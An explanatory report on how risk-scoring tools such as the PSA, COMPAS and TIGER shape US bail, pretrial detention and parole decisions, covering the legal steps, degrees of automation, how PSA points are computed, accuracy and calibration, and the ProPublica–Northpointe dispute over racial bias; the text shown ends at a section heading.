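# Automated decisions on bail, remand and parole: how algorithms are used in US courts and what happens to human judgment

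## What are bail, remand and parole, and where do algorithms enter?

Bail is the set of conditions, sometimes including money, on which a person accused of a crime goes free before trial. Remand is an order to hold the accused in custody until trial without the option of bail; US courts usually call it pretrial detention. Parole is supervised release from prison before the sentence ends, and a board usually decides who gets it.

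In much of the United States, the judge or board making these decisions has a risk score in the file, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss court, be rearrested or return to prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that most tools in use, though often called artificial intelligence, rely on old statistical methods that turn a few recorded facts about a person into a total. They could identify only one tool that used machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

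### From arrest to parole

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on charges of cocaine and marijuana possession, two traffic violations and a gun offense. McKay (2025) uses the case in *Who decides?* to explain bail, and it also shows the early steps of the process.

When police arrest someone without a warrant, a judge must promptly find probable cause (good reason to believe that the person committed a crime) before the state can hold them for long. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *Gerstein v. Pugh* in 1975 and defined "prompt" as within 48 hours in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* in 1991. To justify a longer delay, the government must show a genuine emergency or other extraordinary circumstance, and a weekend does not count as one. The main document at this stage is the probable-cause statement, the officer's sworn account of the grounds for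 the arrest, which language models now sometimes help to write. A risk score has no bearing on the judge's decision, because that decision is about what the person has already done.

In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial specialist has 24 hours to prepare a bail decision. According to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page, the arrested person may refuse an interview, but staff must run a criminal background check and a risk assessment either way. If the person does not qualify for immediate release, the specialist calls a judge. Darcy's *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (2026) lists what the judge receives: the police citation with its account of the charges, a report with the risk scores and a recommendation, the person's record in Kentucky's courts, and any record from other states. The list includes nothing from a defence lawyer. A state statute, reproduced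 by the Kentucky Court of Justice, requires the court to consider whether the defendant might flee, miss the trial or endanger the public, and to take the risk assessment into account.

The judge can release a defendant on a signature and a promise to return, known as release on recognizance. The judge can also set a sum that the defendant owes only if they break the terms, or demand money up front, either the full sum or a share, usually 10%. In White's case Judge Megan Thornton set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Strictly speaking this was not remand, because he could have left at any time by paying, but the distinction makes no practical difference to someone who does not have the money.

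Federal law lists the judge's options more explicitly. The U.S. Code's *Release or detention of a defendant pending trial* allows four orders: release on a promise or an unsecured bond, release on conditions, a temporary hold (to allow for deportation, for example), or detention until trial. The Justice Department's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* explains that any conditions must be the least restrictive that will "reasonably assure" the defendant's appearance and the safety of others. Judges remand defendants when no conditions would give that assurance. The federal system also has its own risk score, the Pretrial Risk Assessment. The courts' journal, *Federal Probation* (2024), published the results of the score's latest revalidation.

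McKay notes that people held in jail before trial are more likely to plead guilty, so a bail decision made in the first day can contribute to a conviction. A judge then passes sentence, and in states with parole, a board may decide the release date.

Wang (2025), in *Parole in Perspective*, examined the 35 states where boards can still grant parole for many or most prison sentences. The report was published by the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, and is openly critical of parole boards, but its survey of statutes and manuals is the fullest recent one. Governors help choose the members in 34 of the 35 states. Boards have between three and 21 seats, usually split into small panels, and some members handle hundreds of decisions a week, spending only minutes on each. Eight states do not allow the applicant a lawyer at the hearing. In Alabama, Georgia and Texas,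 the applicant cannot attend, and the board decides from the file.

The legal test at this stage is vaguer than the one for bail. Wang found that in 24 of the states, the board asks whether there is a reasonable probability that the person will obey the law, or something close to that, and the applicant has to make the case. All 35 boards must consider the seriousness of the original crime, the criminal record or both. About half the statutes also mention conduct and courses completed in prison, and most boards look at a risk score at some point. Approval rates vary widely, with Wyoming's board granting parole to 76% of applicants and South Carolina's to 4%. More than 200,000 people in US prisons are past their parole eligibility date, and those who are refused wait one to 15 years for another hearing, depending on the state.

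### How scoring spread

Prediction entered the system through parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess went through the records of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons, picked out 21 facts that seemed to separate those who succeeded from those who failed, and proposed adding them up for each new applicant. Modern parole tools use much the same logic. The National Institute of Corrections' *Risk Assessment in Parole Decision-Making* describes them as estimating a person's chances from how closely they resemble a sample of people whose outcomes researchers already know.

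Pretrial scoring came later. Manhattan has used it for more than 50 years, according to The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*. Kentucky adopted it statewide in 1976, when the legislature abolished commercial bail bonding, the business of posting bail for a fee, and replaced it with a public pretrial service. Officers interviewed people in jail, scored them on a point scale and telephoned a judge, who had to review the case within 12 hours.

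The commercial tool COMPAS dates from 1998. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), designed it to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment, but its use spread to sentencing. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012. The company publishes little about how COMPAS works.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is public and uses age and eight facts about criminal history. Its backers present it as a replacement for money bail. Kentucky replaced its own tool with the PSA in 2013, according to Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *National Tools*, and Arizona, New Jersey and Utah had also adopted it by 2018. TechShare offers the PSA to Texas magistrates as part of their software. Its *Public Safety Assessment* page makes the usual argument that the tool gives judges information about risk, when they would otherwise rely on the charge and on who can afford to pay.

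Nobody keeps an official register of where scores are used, so it is hard to say exactly how common they are. The best survey is now several years old. In 2019, Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues sent a survey to sheriffs, prosecutors, police chiefs and court clerks in 428 counties, chosen to represent all counties with at least 25,000 people (*The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices*). About 48% of counties had pretrial risk assessment in place. Among counties with more than half a million people, 72% had it or were moving towards it. Only 23% of the officials replied, though at least one replied in about 70% of the counties, and a county was counted as a user if any one official said it was.

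Use of the PSA has grown since then. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four whole states and 148 counties and cities in 24 other states, with a combined population of about 94 million. Dozens of those places joined after 2019, three of them in 2026. Adoption remains uneven because the choice is mostly local. In a Bureau of Justice Assistance survey of 43 states, 54% left the use of pretrial tools to local jurisdictions and 27% set a statewide standard.

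### Five degrees of automation

Courts that use algorithms differ in how much of the decision they leave to people. Alex Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed whose work McKay describes, separates four arrangements: people decide with no algorithm, people see a prediction, people see a prediction and a recommendation, or a rule determines the result. Leaving out the first and splitting the last into three gives five degrees of automation.

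1. **A score is shown.** In the spring of 2011 Kentucky's staff answered twelve questions about each defendant, added up the points to a total between 0 and 24, and told the judge only whether the result was low, moderate or high risk. What to do about it was the judge's affair.

2. **A recommendation is attached.** In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate groups. The questions and the points stayed the same. Places that use the PSA attach advice through a locally written table, the Release Conditions Matrix, which Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* recommends for decisions about release.

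3. **The recommendation is a default that needs reasons to override.** Hawaii's parole law is the clearest case. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Parole procedure; release on parole; terms of parole, recommitment, and reparole*, a prisoner with a low-risk score "shall be granted parole" at the end of the minimum sentence unless there is good cause to refuse or one of five exceptions applies. Pending felony charges are one, and serious misconduct in the previous three years is another. The board must put a refusal in writing with its reasons. It keeps a fair amount of room even so, since another exception covers a long criminal record that points to future crime in spite of the score.

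4. **The score is an eligibility bar.** The example is Louisiana, where since August 2024 a computed score can keep a prisoner from going before the parole board at all.

5. **The outcome is automatic.** Kentucky again supplies the case. Under its Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, staff must release people with low or moderate scores on many minor charges, and no judge hears about it first. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide* dates the scheme to November 2015, when each judge could choose whether to use it, and it became mandatory in January 2017. People who have missed court before or broken release conditions do not qualify. During the Covid-19 pandemic the state's supreme court extended the scheme to the lowest class of felonies, if nonviolent and nonsexual, as Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release* recounts.

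In this report, auto-pilot means a practice in which an algorithm's output settles the outcome and nobody weighs the individual case. Kentucky's automatic release is auto-pilot by design, and so is an eligibility bar for everyone it excludes. A displayed score, a recommendation or a default formally leaves the decision with a person, but any of them can become auto-pilot through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it against other information. A court is on auto-pilot if its judge signs every recommendation without reading it, regardless of what the statute requires.

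Automation bias is hard to detect because a high rate of agreement does not prove it. A judge who agrees with nearly every recommendation may have checked each one and found it sound. Many officials also do not defer to recommendations. Wang found that parole boards in Alabama and West Virginia released far fewer people than their own guidelines recommended in every month of the year examined.

### The case for scores, and the main worry

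The case for scores starts with how judges decide without them. Judges hear about it when someone they release commits a crime, but never find out when someone they jail would have behaved well, and McKay points out that this pushes them towards harshness. Decisions also vary by place. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that the share of cases ending in release without money bail ranged from 5% in one Kentucky county to 68% in another. Where judges did require money, defendants paid it in 17% of cases in one county and 99% in another. The stated purpose of the Bail Reform Act of 1966 was that nobody should "needlessly be detained" because of their financial status. A score gives every court the same starting point, and the PSA, at least, ignores how much money a defendant has. NAPSA, the professional association for pretrial agencies, supports both validated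 assessments and an end to money bail in its 2024 standards. But giving judges a score does not guarantee consistent decisions. Kentucky had been scoring defendants since 1976, and the gaps between its counties persisted. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found a similar spread among individual judges. When the tool advised release, 15% of judges followed the advice less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

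The main worry is that nobody weighs the individual case. In the Leadership Conference's *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, 119 organisations, among them the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, argue that a court may jail an unconvicted person only after a prompt adversarial hearing about that person, with a defence lawyer present and the burden of proof on the prosecution. They argue that a statistical estimate describes a group, and that no algorithm can determine how much risk justifies detention, because that is a political judgement. Where a tool is in use, they want it to bring about release automatically in most cases and never to recommend detention. They therefore don't oppose automation as such, and Kentucky's protocol is much closer to their position than Louisiana's bar is. The two policies differ in who is harmed by a mistake that no human had the chance to catch. The organisations'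 argument is strong against a score that keeps people locked up, but weaker as a defence of current practice, in which the human alternative is often a judge on the telephone with four documents, or a parole panel with a few minutes for each file.

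## How is a risk score worked out?

To work out a PSA score, staff look up nine facts about the arrested person, give each one a fixed number of points, and add up the points. They keep three separate totals: one for the chance of missing court, one for a new arrest, and one for a new arrest for violence. The arithmetic is the same in every jurisdiction that uses the tool, but the advice that follows from the scores varies.

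### The nine facts and their points

Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA, wanted a tool that would work anywhere in the United States without depending on interviews with people in jail, which are expensive and can cause legal trouble. All nine facts therefore come from existing records, and none of them is race or sex. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on a trial of the tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, describes the foundation's aims. The county's assessors searched state and federal databases and scored 15 to 30 people on an average court day.

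These are the points, from the worksheet that Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research publishes:

| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanor conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
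| Past felony conviction | (counted above) | 1 | (counted above) |
| Past violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| **Highest possible total** | **7** | **13** | **7** |

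The totals for missing court and for a new arrest then go onto scales from 1 (lowest risk) to 6:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for missing court | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| Points for a new arrest | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

For violence, the judge sees only whether there is a flag, which appears at four points or more. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids agencies to combine the three results into one. Agencies must also list all nine facts on the report and use software to add up the points, since people make mistakes.

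A hearing counts as missed if the court responded to the absence with a warrant or something similar. A new arrest includes a citation or summons, so it need not involve a night in jail. The list of offenses that count as "violent" differs from state to state. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) includes attempted violence but leaves out threats and harassment.

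A pending charge adds three points in the new-arrest column, more than any other single item. That is as many as a misdemeanor conviction and a jail sentence combined, although a pending charge is only an accusation.

### One defendant in Dane County

A county needs its own table of recommendations to turn scores into advice. The PSA's designers called this table a decision-making framework. In Dane County, a court commissioner used it and had two main options at a first hearing, cash bail or a signature bond. Under a signature bond, the defendant owed money only for breaking the terms, and the county rarely collected it. Greiner and colleagues explain that Wisconsin's procedure for outright remand was so burdensome that nobody used it, and high cash bail served the same purpose instead.

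*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a simplified version of the county's framework as it stood during the trial. This version recommended a signature bond if both scores were below 5 and cash bail if either was 5 or 6. It also recommended cash bail, whatever the scores, for anyone with a violence flag, anyone facing one of several serious violent charges, and anyone handed over by another jurisdiction. The full framework recommended a level of supervision as well.

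Sam, an invented defendant, turned 23 last week. Police arrest him for theft. He has one misdemeanor conviction and one felony conviction, both nonviolent, and was sentenced to six months in jail for the felony. He missed one court date last year and has no other open case.

For missing court, Sam gets one point for having a conviction and two for the recent missed date. These three points convert to a score of 4. For a new arrest, he gets one point for the misdemeanor, one for the felony, one for the missed date and two for the jail sentence. These five points also convert to a score of 4. He has one point for violence, well below the threshold for a flag. The framework recommends a signature bond.

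Now change one fact at a time:

| Version of Sam | Missing court | New arrest | Violence points | Advice in Dane County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3 points, score 4 | 5 points, score 4 | 1 | Signature bond |
| With a pending charge | 4 points, score 4 | 8 points, score 5 | 2 | Cash bail |
| Arrested two weeks earlier, aged 22 | 3 points, score 4 | 7 points, score 5 | 1 | Cash bail |

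A two-week difference in the date of arrest is enough to change the advice from releasing Sam to demanding money. The change comes from using a small number of bands, not from any belief that a man becomes safer overnight on his 23rd birthday. Any system of bands will put some very similar people on opposite sides of a line.

A birthday can also determine whether a defendant gets the violence flag. Suppose a man of 20 with no convictions faces a charge on the violent list, though not one of the most serious, while another case is pending. He gets two points for the charge and one for the pending case, both of which are still only accusations, and one for his age. That is enough for a flag, which in Dane County meant advice to set cash bail. At 21 he would have three points and no flag, and because his other scores are low, the advice would be a signature bond.

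### Where policy enters

The points come from data about past defendants, but much else in the process is a matter of choice, including what to predict. The PSA predicts missed hearings and arrests, which are easier to count than deliberate flight and actual crime. Someone who forgot a hearing counts the same as someone who left the state, if the court issued a warrant for both.

The law also differs on which outcomes matter. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Arizona and Iowa, where judges weighed the risks of new crime and of missing court, with New York, where the statute it cites concerned only the risk of missing court. Wisconsin was in between, because a commissioner could impose conditions to protect the public but could set bail only at the amount necessary to make the defendant appear. Dane County's framework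 is hard to reconcile with that limit on bail. Both changes to Sam's file left his score for missing court at 4, but the advice moved to cash bail because his new-arrest score had gone up.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Triage Score* that predicting what people will do if released does not show whether bail would make a difference. Some defendants will stay out of trouble either way, and some will be rearrested either way. For others bail prevents an arrest, and for a few it may cause one. A high score does not show which people bail would stop. In their summary of the trial's final results, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) estimated that only about 5% of those arrested in Dane County would behave better because of bail.

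The cut-off between bands is also a choice. Even if detention always prevented a new arrest, a county that jailed five people who each had a 20% risk would, on average, prevent one arrest and jail four people needlessly. A cut-off at 20% therefore makes sense only if one new arrest is at least as bad as four needless detentions. At 10%, it would have to be at least as bad as nine. Statistics can show how many people fall on each side of a cut-off, but weighing arrests against needless detentions is a value judgment.

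The findings of two studies of the Dane County data depended on how much weight was given to outcomes such as new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a better rule for the violence flag that would be very unlikely to make matters worse. When they gave a new violent crime fairly little weight, the data supported moving some people into the lower-risk group. When they gave it a lot of weight, their method kept the existing rule. Imai, Jiang and colleagues, using the trial's first year of results, found that the framework's advice might be needlessly severe unless a county gave enough weight to avoiding missed hearings and new crime. Neither team tried to determine the right weight for these outcomes, nor could they have done so with these studies.

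The local court, prosecutors and public defenders usually decide together what advice to attach to each band, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), which reproduces New Jersey's colour-coded version. Their choices depend on state law, local policy goals and what services the area can pay for. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also lists how much misbehaviour a jurisdiction will tolerate. Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) describes the county's framework as reflecting local "policy preferences" alongside statutes and court rules. The county has since replaced the version used in the trial.

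The same score can therefore lead to different advice. With a pending charge, Sam scores 4 and 5 everywhere. In Dane County, that meant cash bail. In Monterey County, California, the recommendation on the report form is a supervision level from 1 to 4, for use if the judge decides on release. Level 1 involves reporting to the probation department and signing up for court reminders; level 4 adds two meetings a month with staff. None of the form's conditions involves money. A county could also keep Dane's two options but raise the cutoff for cash bail from 5 to 6, and all three versions of Sam would then get a signature bond.

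Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard most of the cases in the trial, told Greiner and colleagues that the PSA was the best tool he had, but he gave less weight to the framework because he doubted that it rested on evidence. He suspected that it came from a debate about community standards that people had not had enough time to prepare for. He was also unsure about the list of violent offenses, which, as he understood it, included statutes with words like "shove" but left out firing a gun into a building.

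### COMPAS, TIGER and Pennsylvania's forest

The COMPAS formula is secret, so nobody outside equivant can work through a score as we just did with Sam's, and defendants have difficulty checking theirs. The formula may still be simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, much like the PSA.

Louisiana's corrections department has used TIGER, a risk score for prisoners, since 2018. The sociologist Ed Shihadeh and the lawyer Keith Nordyke developed it at Louisiana State University. *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), a promotional article from the university, says they had 15 years of records on what happened to more than 100,000 people after release. The older tool, LARNA, used 13 questions and put most prisoners in the middle of the range, which Shihadeh thought was useless to a parole board. TIGER puts most of them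 at the low-risk end. Its makers wanted to help the board find people it could safely release, but ProPublica reports that by law only prisoners rated low-risk now qualify for parole.

The statistical method that LSU's article mentions is logistic regression. Tim Reling, a researcher at the corrections department, was describing new versions for men and women and for different kinds of offense, then still in development. The method is a standard one for yes-or-no outcomes and works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Each fact about a person multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Suppose that people with a clean record have a 20% chance of rearrest, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a pending charge doubles the odds, they become 1 to 2, a chance of 33%. If a felony conviction multiplies them by another one and a half, they become 3 to 4, or 43%.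 (The numbers are invented.) In symbols, with *p* for the chance of rearrest:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a number that records a fact, such as 1 for a pending charge and 0 for none, and each *b* is the weight given to that fact. A computer finds the weights that best fit the records of people whose outcomes are already known. Reling's team checked their weights by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the records into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

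The PSA seems to come from the same method. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that its designers apparently ran a logistic regression and rounded each fact's multiplier to a whole number. Adding up rounded multipliers only approximates the equation, but the resulting table fits on one page.

A random forest instead combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits. The computer might divide past parolees into those under 25 and those over, then divide the younger group by number of arrests and the older group by type of offense, continuing until each small group contains people with similar outcomes. The tree assigns a new applicant to one of these groups and forecasts that group's most common outcome. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in the data, so the computer builds hundreds, each from a random draw of the records and with a random selection of facts available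 at each split. The final forecast is the one most trees give.

A random forest finds combinations of factors without the designer having to specify them. In a plain regression, a pending charge has the same effect on the odds at 19 as at 50 unless the designer writes in an exception. The PSA has one such exception, the extra point for a violent charge at age 20 or younger. A forest can pick up hundreds if the data contain them. The drawback is that it doesn't produce a table of points. A parole board could rerun an applicant's case with a different birthday to see whether the forecast changed, but it couldn't trace the change to a line in a table.

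The machine-learning tool that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found at Pennsylvania's parole board was a forest of this kind, which the statistician Richard Berk described in 2017. Hamilton et al. (2022) describe another machine-learning tool, PATTERN, which the federal Bureau of Prisons uses to assign inmates to programs and treatment. Its developers applied boosted regression to the records of 222,970 released prisoners. This technique builds a model in stages, each correcting the errors of the one before.

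### Why most tools are still point systems

Agencies probably keep formulas simple enough to print mainly because they can expect only a small gain from more complicated methods. Machine learning does best with rich material such as images, sound and text, but a risk score usually uses only a few entries on a form, such as age, criminal record, pending charges and perhaps employment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether newer methods predict crime any better than old ones from inputs like these.

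A scoring rule that can be printed is useful to a court. Ben-Michael and colleagues argue more generally that governments often use fixed, published rules because they have to account for their decisions. If Sam's report shows a pending charge and his defence lawyer knows that the case ended last month, the lawyer can show in a minute that his new-arrest score should be 4, not 5. If the score came from a random forest, the lawyer would need the software and someone to run it.

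Another reason for using whole numbers was that staff could easily add them up by hand. This no longer applies to the PSA, because staff must now use software, which could just as easily apply the unrounded equation or a random forest.

The shortage of detailed data may also be temporary. Language models can turn the text of probable-cause statements into numbers that a statistical model can use. Imai, Shin and colleagues used an open language model to do this with officers' statements from four Utah counties, so that their evaluation of the PSA could account for what the judges had read.

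## How accurate are the scores, and do they err equally across racial groups?

Risk scores predict rearrest only moderately better than chance. Whether they are fair to Black defendants depends partly on which errors one counts, and two reasonable tests of fairness give opposite results on the same data.

The share of a score's predictions that come true is a poor measure of how well it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time but useless. COMPAS is a less extreme example. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, rechecked the records of 6,216 defendants in Broward County, Florida. If a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending, COMPAS was correct for 66% of them. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for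 64%. Unlike that blanket prediction, however, COMPAS gives a judge some help in telling defendants apart, since about 52% of those with medium or high scores reoffended, against 24% of those with low scores.

### How well the scores rank people

Researchers usually report the AUC, which measures how well scores rank people by risk. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, described two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County. Brisha Borden, 18, had a juvenile record for misdemeanors. She and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when a woman shouted. COMPAS rated her risk of reoffending 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, 41, had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and was caught shoplifting tools. COMPAS rated his risk 3. Over the next two years Borden faced no new charges, while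 Prater broke into a warehouse and went back to prison.

COMPAS gave Borden a higher score than Prater, but Prater reoffended and Borden did not. An AUC of 0.7 means that if we repeatedly draw one person who reoffends and one who does not, the reoffender will have the higher score in about seven pairs out of ten, counting each tie as half. The other three pairs will be ranked wrongly, as Borden and Prater were. The AUC doesn't give either person's chance of reoffending.

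*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75, counting only studies with more than 500 people and no involvement by the tool's developers. Smaller studies and developers' own studies typically reported higher figures.

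People disagree about whether 0.7 is good. Desmarais and colleagues called the accuracy of pretrial tools "acceptable". COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, has described 0.70 and above as satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 as low to moderate. Other researchers call 0.71 a large effect. Fazel and colleagues refused to use such labels because the published cut-offs are inconsistent and because how accurate a score needs to be depends on what a court does with it.

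Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias, although they concede that their checklist came from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. Researchers in American studies often had access to only one state's records, so someone who moved to another state and was arrested there would count as a success.

National ranges are also a poor guide to how well a tool works in a particular courthouse. In January 2025 Policy Research published a validation of the PSA in Pennington County, South Dakota, based on 4,570 cases from 2018 to 2021. The new-arrest score was fair at separating people at higher and lower risk. The missed-court score was poor at it, and the researchers advised the county to use that score only for decisions about services. A judge there would have learned very little from Sam's 4 for missing court. Both scores worked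 better for white people than for Native Americans, and better for men than for women. About two-thirds of the people released on their own recognizance came to court and had no new charges.

### Whether the percentages are right

A tool can rank people well and still get their risks badly wrong. If it doubled everyone's true risk, people with a 20% chance of rearrest would get 40% and people with a 40% chance would get 80%. The order and the AUC would stay the same, but a judge who took the figures literally would jail too many people. Checking the tool's calibration would reveal this error, because about 20% of the people given a 20% risk should be rearrested.

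Studies rarely report calibration. Fazel and colleagues found calibration figures in two of 36 studies, both of Static-99, a tool for people convicted of sexual offenses. In the larger study, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other the ratio was 1.3, but the sample was so small that the tool might have predicted slightly too few reoffenders or nearly twice as many as there were. Calibration can be tested with ordinary records. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used prison and police data on 1,770 people to test both the ranking and the calibration of a tool called OxRec.

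The same score can also correspond to different reoffending rates in different groups. In Broward County, about 61% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

Even a perfectly calibrated tool may be unable to tell which defendants police will rearrest. If 100 defendants have files containing the same facts, and police will rearrest 40 of them, the tool correctly gives each one a 40% risk. It cannot identify the 40 because nothing in the files distinguishes them from the other 60.

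More information can help. A further fact, such as a drug problem, might divide 100 people into 20 with an 80% risk and 80 with a 30% risk. But four of the 20 would still stay out of trouble, and 24 of the 80 would get into trouble.

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp compare risk scores to car insurance, where nobody expects the insurer to know which drivers will crash. The comparison fairly describes what a score can do, but it is less convincing as a defence of using one to jail people. An insurer only needs to get the average right, because everyone's premiums pay for the crashes, while a court has to decide about each person.

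### What a rearrest measures

Most of these studies measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. Police never hear about many crimes, and the ones they discover depend partly on where they look.

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 40 out of every 100 people released commit another crime. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 30 of the 40, but arrest only 20 in the second. A tool that predicted a 30% risk in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second would pass a calibration test because its predictions match the arrest rates, even though people in both reoffended at the same rate. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, makes a similar argument about the information used to calculate a score. A criminal record also reflects past policing, so heavy patrols can raise someone's score and then make the score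 look accurate. The size of this effect is hard to measure because there is no complete record of crime to compare with the arrests.

The definition of reoffending matters too. ProPublica's definition included misdemeanors such as driving with an expired license, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. Few people would want a court to jail someone because they are likely to drive with an expired license.

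Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest putting more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates. This is sensible, but it does not show that the scores are reliable, because in Pennington County the score for missed court dates was the one that failed.

### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial and searched court records up to April 2016 for new offenses. COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica treated medium and high together as "higher risk", because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores.

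ProPublica's main finding was that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite error, a low score for someone who did reoffend, was more common for white defendants, at 48% against 28%. When ProPublica compared defendants of the same sex, with similar ages and criminal histories and the same later record, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. COMPAS does not use race, but it uses facts that vary with race. For example, Black defendants tend to be younger, and youth raises the score.

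Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of bias. The company argued that a given label meant much the same for both races. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring that a larger share of Black defendants reoffended overall, and of inflating the false positives by counting medium scores as high.

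The objection to counting medium scores does not help Northpointe much. ProPublica replied that when it counted only high scores, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have received one. Flores and colleagues, who disputed ProPublica's analysis, found nearly the same ratio, with high scores for 14% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 5% of white ones.

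ProPublica also made a mistake in this exchange. It concluded that white defendants with medium or high scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with such scores, but its own table shows reoffending rates of 59% for the white defendants and 63% for the Black defendants. ProPublica based its conclusion on the finding that medium or high scores were 2.2 times as common among white reoffenders as among white non-reoffenders, while the ratio for Black defendants was only 1.6. Such a score therefore raised the estimated odds of reoffending more for white defendants, but from a lower starting point.

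Flores and colleagues reanalysed the data using the usual test for bias in educational and psychological testing, which checks whether the same score predicts the same outcome in each group. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. In the low band, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were rearrested, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium band and 73% and 75% in the high band. They concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias. They also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people under supervision after conviction, not for defendants awaiting trial. The objection is fair, but it is more a criticism of Broward County than of ProPublica, which tested the tool as the county was using it.

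Three years later Barenstein found an error that both sides had missed. ProPublica wanted to follow everyone for two years, so it should have dropped anyone scored after April 1, 2014. It dropped only those who had not reoffended, which wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data. Northpointe had reused the same data, as had Flores and colleagues, so the reoffending rates in all three analyses were too high.

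| | Black defendants, as published | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, as published | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Reoffenders who had a low score | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Reoffended, among those with medium or high scores | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The correction did not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had handled those people correctly. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction weakens Northpointe's case more. In the corrected data, just under half of the white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, and the racial gap on the company's preferred measure grew from about four percentage points to about six.

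### Why a score cannot pass both tests

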